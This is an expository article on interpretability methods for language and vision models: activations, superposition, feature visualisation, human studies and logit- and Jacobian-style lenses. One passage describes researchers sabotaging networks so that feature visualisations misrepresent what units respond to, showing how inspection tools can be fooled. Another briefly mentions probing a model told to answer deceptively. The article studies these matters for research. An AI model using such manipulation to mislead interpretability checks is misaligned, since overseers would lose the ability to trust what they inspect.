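# Explaining the internal representations of language models without example images

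## What has to be explained inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. These lists contain whatever the network has extracted from the text, such as the topic, the grammar, or the sense of an ambiguous word, but nobody can read them directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for. Those who study image models can do part of this by looking at a few pictures that strongly activate a unit inside the model. Those who study language models have no such pictures, so they have had to find other ways to explain the numbers.

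### From a sentence to a prediction

A program called a tokeniser first splits a sentence such as "They fished from the bank" into tokens, which are pieces of text drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Common short words are usually one token each, but rarer words are often split into several. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) gives the example of "corkscrew", which the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits into "c", "orks" and "crew".

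The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. At this stage "bank" gets the same numbers whether the sentence is about rivers or loans, because the lookup depends only on the token.

Context comes in through the layers. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between positions. For the token "bank" it computes a weight for every token up to and including "bank", and gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward part then transforms each position on its own. Both parts add their output to what was already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out. Leaving aside some rescaling, the rule for one layer is:

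new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. It equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A model's representation of its inputs is the set of activations it computes for them, viewed as carrying information. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so it would compute 160 activations, or 655,360 numbers, for a five-token sentence.

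After the last layer, a second table called the unembedding converts the activation at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities are the model's prediction of what follows "bank".

In models of this kind, attention uses only the current and earlier words, so the activation at "bank" can contain information from "fished" but not from any later word.

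### Directions, features and cosine similarity

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space, and activations differ in how far they lie along it. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about money". Usage of "feature" varies, and Barez and colleagues apply the word to the geometric structure that carries the property.

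Much of the field assumes that features correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form is that every activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, with weights that depend on the input. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

The usual measure of how alike two activations are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

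cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose each activation vector had only three numbers. Let "bank" in "They fished from the bank" be a = (2, 1, 2), and let "shore" in "They fished from the shore" be b = (1, 2, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives a · b = 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. If "bank" in "They borrowed from the bank" were c = (2, −2, 1), also of length 3, its cosine with a would be 4/9, or about 0.44. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in a would leave these cosines unchanged, because cosine doesn't depend on length.

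Nearly the same arithmetic measures how far an activation lies along a direction. The direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its dot product is 2.2 with a and −0.4 with c. If that direction stood for water, the fishing sentence would score high on it and the borrowing sentence would not.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) made such comparisons on real models in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They took pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's two activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. Yet the next-token predictions for the two sentences differed most in the late layers. Some of the sentences, such as "The bank of the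 river was muddy", put the clue after the ambiguous word, where attention from that word cannot reach it, so part of the measured distance must come from other differences between the sentences' openings. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model treats two inputs alike because their activations have a high cosine.

### Why single neurons are seldom the unit

A single neuron is an obvious candidate for explanation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for an individual value inside the feed-forward part, just after its nonlinear function. Some neurons seem at first to respond to only one kind of text. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) examines one in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and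 even the misspelling "exmaple". Almost everything that pushes this neuron above a value of 5 is a phrase of that sort, but many other prompts activate it more weakly. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it, a layer of n dimensions can represent many more than n features by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in one number. Suppose "river" moves the number to +1 and "money" moves it to −1. A decoder that reads positive values as river and negative values as money goes wrong only when a text has both, because they cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, both appear in one text in 10,000, and the decoder accounts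 for about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best purely linear readout never accounts for more than 50%, however rare the features are. Rare features can therefore share a number with little loss of information, but a linear readout can miss much of what is stored.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that each neuron would also respond to several features if the feature directions were perfectly separate but rotated away from the neuron axes. Either way, the single neuron is a poor unit of analysis. Most researchers now look for directions instead, often with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of active units.

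### Three objects of explanation

Explaining what a model does with "They fished from the bank" could mean explaining one activation, one direction or the arrangement of many inputs.

Explaining the activation at "bank" means describing what the model has encoded at this token in this text, which is usually a mixture. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, followed four uses of "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They split each activation into directions with independent component analysis, a classical statistical technique, and labelled the directions by hand. All four uses were identical at the embedding. By an early layer, the activation for "bank" in "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults" combined directions labelled business, organisation, pay and water with one that responds to words following "a". "Financial institution" would be a fair summary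 of that activation, but it would leave out a good deal, including the water direction and the one for words following "a".

Explaining a direction requires finding what it responds to across texts, and any one sentence is a single data point. Liu and Han traced a direction that they had labelled financial. It stayed close to zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. In a sentence about a visit to the bank, it rose around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Someone who looked only at "bank" might have mistaken the direction for a detector of that word.

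The similarity structure is the pattern of which inputs a model places close together and which far apart. To study it for "bank", one would collect the word's activations from hundreds of sentences and check whether the activation from the fishing sentence is closer to those from sentences about shores or those from sentences about loans. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) plotted six senses of "bank" in BERT, an older Google model that uses the words on both sides of a token, and some of the senses formed clearly separate clusters. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) did the same for "die". Its plot has distinct clusters for three meanings, and within one of them the sentences are ordered roughly by how many people died.

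Explaining one of these objects does not explain the others. For instance, rotating all the activations together changes their coordinates but preserves every cosine between them, so even a complete map of the similarities would not be enough to identify which direction represents money.

### Why text is hard to show

The natural way to explain a direction or a cluster is to show a handful of exemplars, which are inputs that convey what it responds to. Exemplars for a vision model are images, and a person can scan nine of them at once, but exemplars for a language model are passages, which a person has to read one after another.

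A reader can't tell from the look of a passage which part activates a direction. It may be one word or a relation between words some distance apart. Liu and Han measured how much text it takes to activate a direction. A direction for the word "after" scored 1.0, and one in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to repeated labels with rising numbers scored 9.2. Directions in deeper layers generally required more context.

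Text after a token can also mislead a person explaining the model's activation at that token, because the model hasn't processed that text yet. The last "bank" in Liu and Han's paragraph is "a bank of earth holding the river in place", which any human reader takes for a riverbank. But at that token GPT-2 had processed only the text up to that point, which had just mentioned counters, accounts and vaults, and the activation contained finance directions.

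Many properties of text also vary together. Passages about banking tend to share a formal tone, certain sentence patterns and vocabulary, and a direction could be responding to any of these. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, mention a concept that happens to coincide with the language of the text. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a classifier seems to find grammatical categories in a model's activations but may be detecting particular words, since most words belong mainly to one category.

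With images, a researcher can get around some of this by adjusting the input a little at a time and watching the response, because pixel brightness varies smoothly. Tokens are discrete, so the vocabulary has no entry one per cent of the way from "bank" to "river". Earlier researchers tried searching the embedding space, where points in between do exist, but Thompson and colleagues report that moving the result to the nearest real token can lose much of the activation.

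### Information present and information used

If a method recovers "river" from the activation at "bank", that shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it, so that changing it would change the output. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model answered incorrectly, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) recovered the right answer from the final layer 74% of the time. A model can therefore have the right information in its last layer and still output a wrong answer.

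To test whether a model uses information, researchers change or delete it and see what happens to the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recently opened bracket that is still open. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions, but blocking attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy on widely spaced pairs by about 97 percentage points.

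That looks like a clear case of information that is present but unused, though further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attention computation does use the depth and distance directions. A deletion that doesn't change the model's behaviour is only weak evidence that the deleted information was unused, because a redundant copy elsewhere in the network may preserve the behaviour.

The split is less clean in a full-sized model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder. The model had to answer "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. Deleting features that ranked highly both for the probe and for the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Deleting features that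 ranked highly for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Much of what the probe relied on had only a small effect on the answers.

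## How example images explain vision models, and how well they do it

Researchers have explained what happens inside vision models largely by showing example images, and they have tested those images on thousands of people.

Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a number at every position. Researchers call one filter's output a unit, and usually average it over all positions to get a single activation for the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and process these much as a language model processes tokens. In both designs, researchers use example images to explain a direction, and a unit is a direction along one coordinate axis.

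### Retrieving images and synthesising them

The simplest method is to search a dataset. A researcher runs the model on every photograph in a collection such as ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, and displays the photographs that activate the unit most. Many displays add a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks where in each photograph the unit responds.

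A single photograph of a dog on a lawn cannot show whether the unit responds to dogs, ears, fur or grass. Researchers therefore show a grid, commonly of nine to 25 images, and the viewer looks for what they share. If the other photographs show dogs on sofas and beaches, the unit is probably not responding to grass. Grids can also represent groups of images instead of directions, as in Representational Difference Explanations, a method for comparing how two models arrange the same inputs.

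A search can return only photographs that are in the dataset, and a grid of the top photographs can't separate things that nearly always appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of dog eyes, which usually appear with dog faces. A unit that responds only to the eyes could have nearly the same top photographs as one that responds to the whole face.

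Feature visualisation is meant to get around this by constructing an image from scratch. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, set out the procedure for current networks. It starts from random noise. The computer works out how the unit's activation f(x) would change if each pixel of the image x became slightly brighter, and then moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the activation:

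x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

The number η sets the step size. Each step changes the image but not the network's weights. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps for each image.

A two-pixel example shows how gradient ascent can produce noise. Suppose a unit computes f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient is (1, −1). Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with step size η = 0.1, the first step gives (0.6, 0.4) and raises the activation from 0 to 0.2. After five steps the image reaches (1, 0), the strongest possible contrast. In a full-sized image, pushing neighbours apart like this produces speckle. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the gradients of real networks often have large fine-grained components like this, so plain gradient ascent tends to end in an image that activates the unit strongly but looks like noise to a person.

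Regularisers are penalties or constraints that favour more natural images. With a penalty R, the search maximises f(x) − λR(x) instead of f(x) alone. In the two-pixel case, with R(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² and λ = 2, the best contrast falls from 1 to 0.25. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined several regularisers. They penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, altered the image at random between steps so that only robust patterns survived, and adjusted the waves that make up the image instead of its individual pixels. A later method, MACO, fixes each wave's strength at a value typical of natural images and optimises only its phase, which determines where the peaks fall.

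Regularisers make the images easier to recognise, but they also affect what the images show. The contrast of 0.25 depends on λ as well as on the unit, and a different penalty would have produced a different image.

### Tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well such images help people predict how units in the middle of a network respond. It used GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network also known as InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 10 participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method, and 92% of the time with ordinary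 photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no contrasting ones, accuracy fell to about 64% and 73%, respectively. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than lay people.

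Photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the explanations are meant to describe how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but synthetic images could still be better for separating what activates a unit from what usually appears with it, such as an eye from the face around it.

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether reference images help people judge which parts of a photograph activate a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with part of it covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath. In one copy the square sat where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants looked at nine reference images, or none, and chose the copy that they thought still activated the unit more. Each condition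 had 50 crowd workers. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, including plain photographs, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored about 63%. Synthetic images therefore had no measurable advantage over the other kinds, and no kind helped much. However, a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters.

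*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an occlusion test of the same design with 174 participants. People who saw synthetic images made by MACO, a newer method, chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw images made by the 2017 method.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) examined whether vision models have become easier to explain as they have grown since GoogLeNet. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine models, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Accuracy was also higher with photographs than with synthetic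 images wherever the two were compared.

However, participants in the two-choice test can apparently use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. The 2023 study had put ResNet-50 ahead, at 83% against 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, at about 27 points against about 23. The experiments of Borowski and colleagues had the same format, so some of their 92% probably comes from elimination too.

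Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice format with two other tasks. They tested features that were directions from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs with heatmaps and one synthetic image. They either clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new photograph, or wrote a short description of the feature. To score a click, the researchers ranked the chosen spot by activation among all the pixels in the new photograph's heatmap, then rescaled the rank so that a spot with average activation would score 50. For example, if the average lies at the 80th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 75.

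The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. The median click score was 86 for ViT-B, which was trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of matching size. People's descriptions of the newer models' features also fitted the images less well and agreed less with one another. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were. Features were easier to interpret in models where they activated in compact regions of the image.

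### When a synthetic image misleads

Low scores could just mean that synthetic images are hard to read. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raises the more serious problem that a synthetic image can be clear yet have nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs.

Researchers deliberately altered networks to show that a feature visualisation can misrepresent what a unit responds to. They added a small component that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and changes a unit's behaviour depending on which it receives. The unit still responded to photographs of feathers, but its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make the visualisation show the Mona Lisa. After they had changed every visualisation in GoogLeNet's last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they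 made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

Few researchers work with sabotaged networks, so the more important test used an ordinary GoogLeNet. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so Geirhos and colleagues could check whether the visualisation for "cat" activates the earlier layers as cat photographs do. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third. This result concerns one network and one visualisation method, but researchers developed that method on this network.

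Units that behave differently can also have identical feature visualisations. Suppose one unit's activation equals the brightness of the image, from 0 for black to 1 for white, while a second unit's activation stays close to 0 until brightness reaches 0.9 and then climbs steeply to 1. Both have their maximum at white and their minimum at black, so their feature visualisations are the same, yet at a brightness of 0.8 the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is almost 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the maximum and minimum can guarantee better predictions of a unit's activation than always guessing the midpoint between them. Their proof concerns the worst case, and the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured suggests that trained networks are usually more predictable than that, at least for images at the extremes.

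Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with dataset images, though they note that someone with access to the model can manipulate those too. They also suggest that better methods may have to give up maximising activations. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) presents a method that does this. It records how strongly the channels in several layers respond to a set of real reference images, then adjusts a synthetic image until the channels' responses to it have a similar distribution. For a unit in the middle of the network, the reference images are the photo patches that activate it most, and the method gives more weight to channels that matter to that unit.

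VITAL's images are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, named the correct class for 67% of the images that VITAL made from a ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' free descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct class. But VITAL starts from real images, so for inner units it can reveal little that the top photographs don't already show. It also forces the responses in chosen layers to resemble the responses to photographs, so high similarity in those layers would be weak evidence that the problem is solved.

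### What the strongest images leave out

Both retrieval and synthesis find images at the top of a unit's activation range. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 rank above the 99th percentile, so a grid of the top nine shows none of the images around that level. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how this affects people's understanding of units. They kept the same reference images but drew the test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell close to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not necessarily understandable in the harder ones.

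The weaker activations may reflect a different behaviour, which the top images could not be expected to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, but two overlapping kinds of response can also add up to a smooth curve. Either way, the top images explain only a small part of what the unit does.

A unit with several meanings causes a related problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has a category for features whose top images fall into groups with different content. A viewer can spot these if more than one group appears in the grid. But if a unit's activation reaches 10 for cat faces and only 6 for cars, the nine strongest images may all be cats, and gradient ascent may also settle on a cat. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed synthesising a separate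 image for each kind of input that activates a unit, which partly solves the problem. Sparse autoencoders are another partial remedy. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* finds, using a benchmark based on a large user study, that their latents are considerably more likely than ordinary neurons to have a single meaning.

Even when a feature has a single meaning, an explanation based on example images can confuse the subject with the background. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for which the most strongly activating photographs show birds on branches. A model shown those photographs wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but the feature seems to respond to the branches.

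### Vision research turns to words

That description came from a vision-language model, which combines an image encoder with a language model. Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, too many for people to inspect one by one, so researchers increasingly use these models to write the explanations. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025) does this using the image regions that activate each feature. These descriptions inherit the images' biases.

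Ferrando and colleagues tried to explain features without the photographs. They gave the vision-language model a blank white image, added one feature's direction to the encoder's activations at every position, and prompted the model to describe the image. For the branch feature, the output was "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

To score a description, the researchers had an image generator draw it and measured how often the drawing activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For features in Google's Gemma 3, descriptions from steering alone scored 67.5%, where chance is 50%, and descriptions from the top five photographs with heatmaps scored 79.1%. The best method, steering the model while it processed those photographs, scored 83.8%. So steering alone was worse than example images, but it supplied information that the images lacked.

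It helped mainly in cases like the branches. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the activating regions. In InternVL3, the second model they studied, descriptions based on photographs with heatmaps named an animal in 41.7% of these cases where steering had described a background. When the researchers hid everything except the activating regions, the figure was 6.3%. Because these cases were selected, the error must be rarer among features in general.

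In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (CVPR Findings, 2026), Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto explain a single decision instead of a direction. They observe that methods that match a whole image to text tend to describe whatever is most prominent. One such method returned "cushions" for a photograph that a classifier had labelled "cat". Their method, TEXTER, first estimates how much each unit contributed to the decision and selects the top six. It then synthesises an image that activates those six together, converts the classifier's activations for this image into CLIP's space, and picks the closest phrases from about 130 candidates written by other AI models. For the cat photograph, it returned "whisker spots".

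The synthetic image is the weak point, given what Geirhos and colleagues found. Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier gave it the same class as the original photograph. For a vision transformer, it did so only 11% of the time with ordinary units, but 99% of the time with latents from a sparse autoencoder. For ResNet-50, using the autoencoder lowered agreement from 92% to 83%. Agreement shows that the image preserves something that matters to the decision, although the network may process it along a different path. TEXTER's phrases also matched the synthetic images better than the older method's did, but TEXTER chose its phrases to fit those same images, so the comparison favours it.

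### What a viewer gets from images

Interpreting features from images can be slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people named two features, using five top images for each, and then predicted the activation of individual patches in further images. This took them 25 minutes on average. People's confidence in their understanding can also be misleading. Among the six models that Colin and colleagues tested, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but those features had the lowest click scores and the least agreement between descriptions.

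Few methods work better than example images for giving a first impression, though. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, crowd workers typically took four to nine seconds to look at the references, compare two altered photographs and answer. They needed no training in machine learning.

Viewers can also often tell which part of an image matters. The occlusion experiment gave only modest support for this, but it used single units and no heatmaps. The 2026 study used sparse autoencoder features and heatmaps, and its participants usually clicked well inside the more active part of a photograph they had never seen. When people could locate a model's features, they could generally describe them too, with a correlation of 0.84 across models between the click scores and the fit of the descriptions.

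## Reading an activation by its nearest words and sentences

People can interpret a unit in a vision model because they recognise what is in the photographs that activate it. Researchers can explain an activation in a language model in much the same way, by finding similar vectors whose meaning they already know. The result is a short list of words or sentences that describes a single activation, although the same calculation also works on a direction.

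### One procedure with different reference vectors

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that several older methods share. The procedure takes an activation h and a collection of reference vectors, each with a human-readable label.

1. Score h against every reference vector, using the cosine or the dot product.
2. Take the k vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their labels.

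The methods differ mainly in their reference vectors. The embedding lens uses the rows of the embedding table, which hold no context, and the logit lens uses the rows of the unembedding, which scores possible next tokens. LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduce, uses activations that the model computed for words in ordinary sentences. (Researchers also use nearest neighbours to compare whole models, by counting how many neighbours an input has in common in both.)

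In this example with invented numbers, the activation at "bank" in "They fished from the bank" is again h = (2, 1, 2), and there are only four candidate words.

| Word | Embedding row, cosine with h | Unembedding row, dot product with h | Stored activation, cosine with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | (2, 2, 1): 0.89 | (0, 1, 1): 3 | (2, −2, 1), from "They borrowed from the bank": 0.44 |
| shore | (−1, 2, 2): 0.44 | (1, 0, 1): 4 | (1, 2, 2), from "They fished from the shore": 0.89 |
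| loan | (2, −1, −2): −0.11 | (1, 0, −1): 0 | (2, −2, −1), from "They repaid the loan": 0 |
| and | (−2, 2, 1): 0 | (1, 2, 1): 6 | (−2, −1, 2), from "boats and nets": −0.11 |

With k = 1, the embedding lens returns "bank", the token itself. The logit lens returns "and", a likely next word, with a probability of 84% after the softmax. A search of the stored activations returns "shore", along with the sentence it came from, and the "bank" of the borrowing sentence ranks well below it. These readings are compatible because an activation can encode the current token, its sense and a prediction of the next token at once.

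The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The dot product favours long vectors, and the longest unembedding row is the one for "and". Cosine similarity would have put "shore" first in that column, with 0.94 against 0.82 for "and".

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one:

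lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before U. This can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a late-layer activation is already close to its final form. In early layers the output is often a list of word fragments.

The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, adds a small correction to each layer's activation h, replacing it with h + Wh + b before applying the unembedding. Each layer has its own matrix W and constant vector b, trained so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and reliable than the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues call "often brittle".

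However, a lens trained to match the final prediction may reveal little about the steps that lead to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt concerned the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, where the obvious way to reach "red" is to identify the planet as Mars first. With layer depth scaled from 0 (first) to 100 (last), the tuned lens's top word was "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens returned both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58.

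Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activation would change the final-layer activations at the same position and at all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then apply the unembedding:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case where J leaves h unchanged. Because the average covers later positions, the J-lens can return words the model may produce later, as well as the next one. On the planet prompt, it returned "color", then "Mars", then "red".

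Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses more systematically on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six, and the tuned lens did worst overall. On two-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction given by either other lens.

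In the same study, the tuned lens predicted the model's final output best at every depth, and the J-lens predicted it worst. This fits what Belrose and colleagues found, since they trained the tuned lens to predict that output. But good predictions are weak evidence that a lens describes the activation. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

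A J-lens reading describes only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations by adding up a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, and these sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Still, that small part had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced the chosen item's direction with that of another item. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part that J-lens directions could express, but in only 5% when they swapped only the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance.

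*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports that several of the paper's experiments also worked on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and return some false ones, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The J-lens has done worse on small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

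A variant called the R-lens gives clearer readings in early layers. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, treat some of the model's nonlinear parts as constants when they calculate the effect of a change, so fewer errors build up on the way back from the last layer. When one model processed "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens returned "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models but did better as model size grew. It finds relevant words in some of the early-layer activations that the J-lens reads poorly, which suggests that those poor readings are partly a fault of the J-lens method.

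### Reading images inside a language model

Some of the best evidence on nearest-neighbour reading comes from language models that receive images, because researchers can check the words against the picture.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained without text. A single linear layer from earlier work converted each image patch into a vector that GPT-J could process in place of a word embedding. GPT-J could then caption images, but the five tokens nearest to each vector matched the images no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation into words happens deeper inside the model.

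To find the neurons responsible, they selected the 100 neurons that contributed most to the first noun of each image's caption, and applied the logit lens to the direction that each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron that responds to horses gave "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the selected neurons gave lists of mostly real words. Some match with the image was expected, because the researchers had chosen neurons that promote the caption's noun. But the areas where the neurons responded also overlapped with the objects in the images more than those of random neurons from the same layers did. Disabling 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons cut the noun's probability by 80% on average, while disabling as many random ones had little effect.

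Krojer and colleagues studied vision-language models, in which a small network called a connector turns each image patch into a visual token, a vector that the language model processes like a word. They suspected that the embedding table was the wrong place to look for a visual token's neighbours, so they ran 2.99 million short Visual Genome captions through each language model and stored the activations from eight layers. They kept at most 20 activations per vocabulary token in each layer. A visual token's neighbours can come from any of these layers. For a patch showing part of a church tower, one neighbour was "clocks" in the caption "large tower with clocks".

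The study covered 15 vision-language models. Nine paired one of three language models with one of three image encoders, with only the connector trained, and six were existing models with up to 72 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5 was shown the image with the patch marked and the five nearest words, and it counted the visual token as interpretable if at least one word was related to the image. The word could name something visible in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over all models and layers, GPT-5 counted 68% of visual tokens as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

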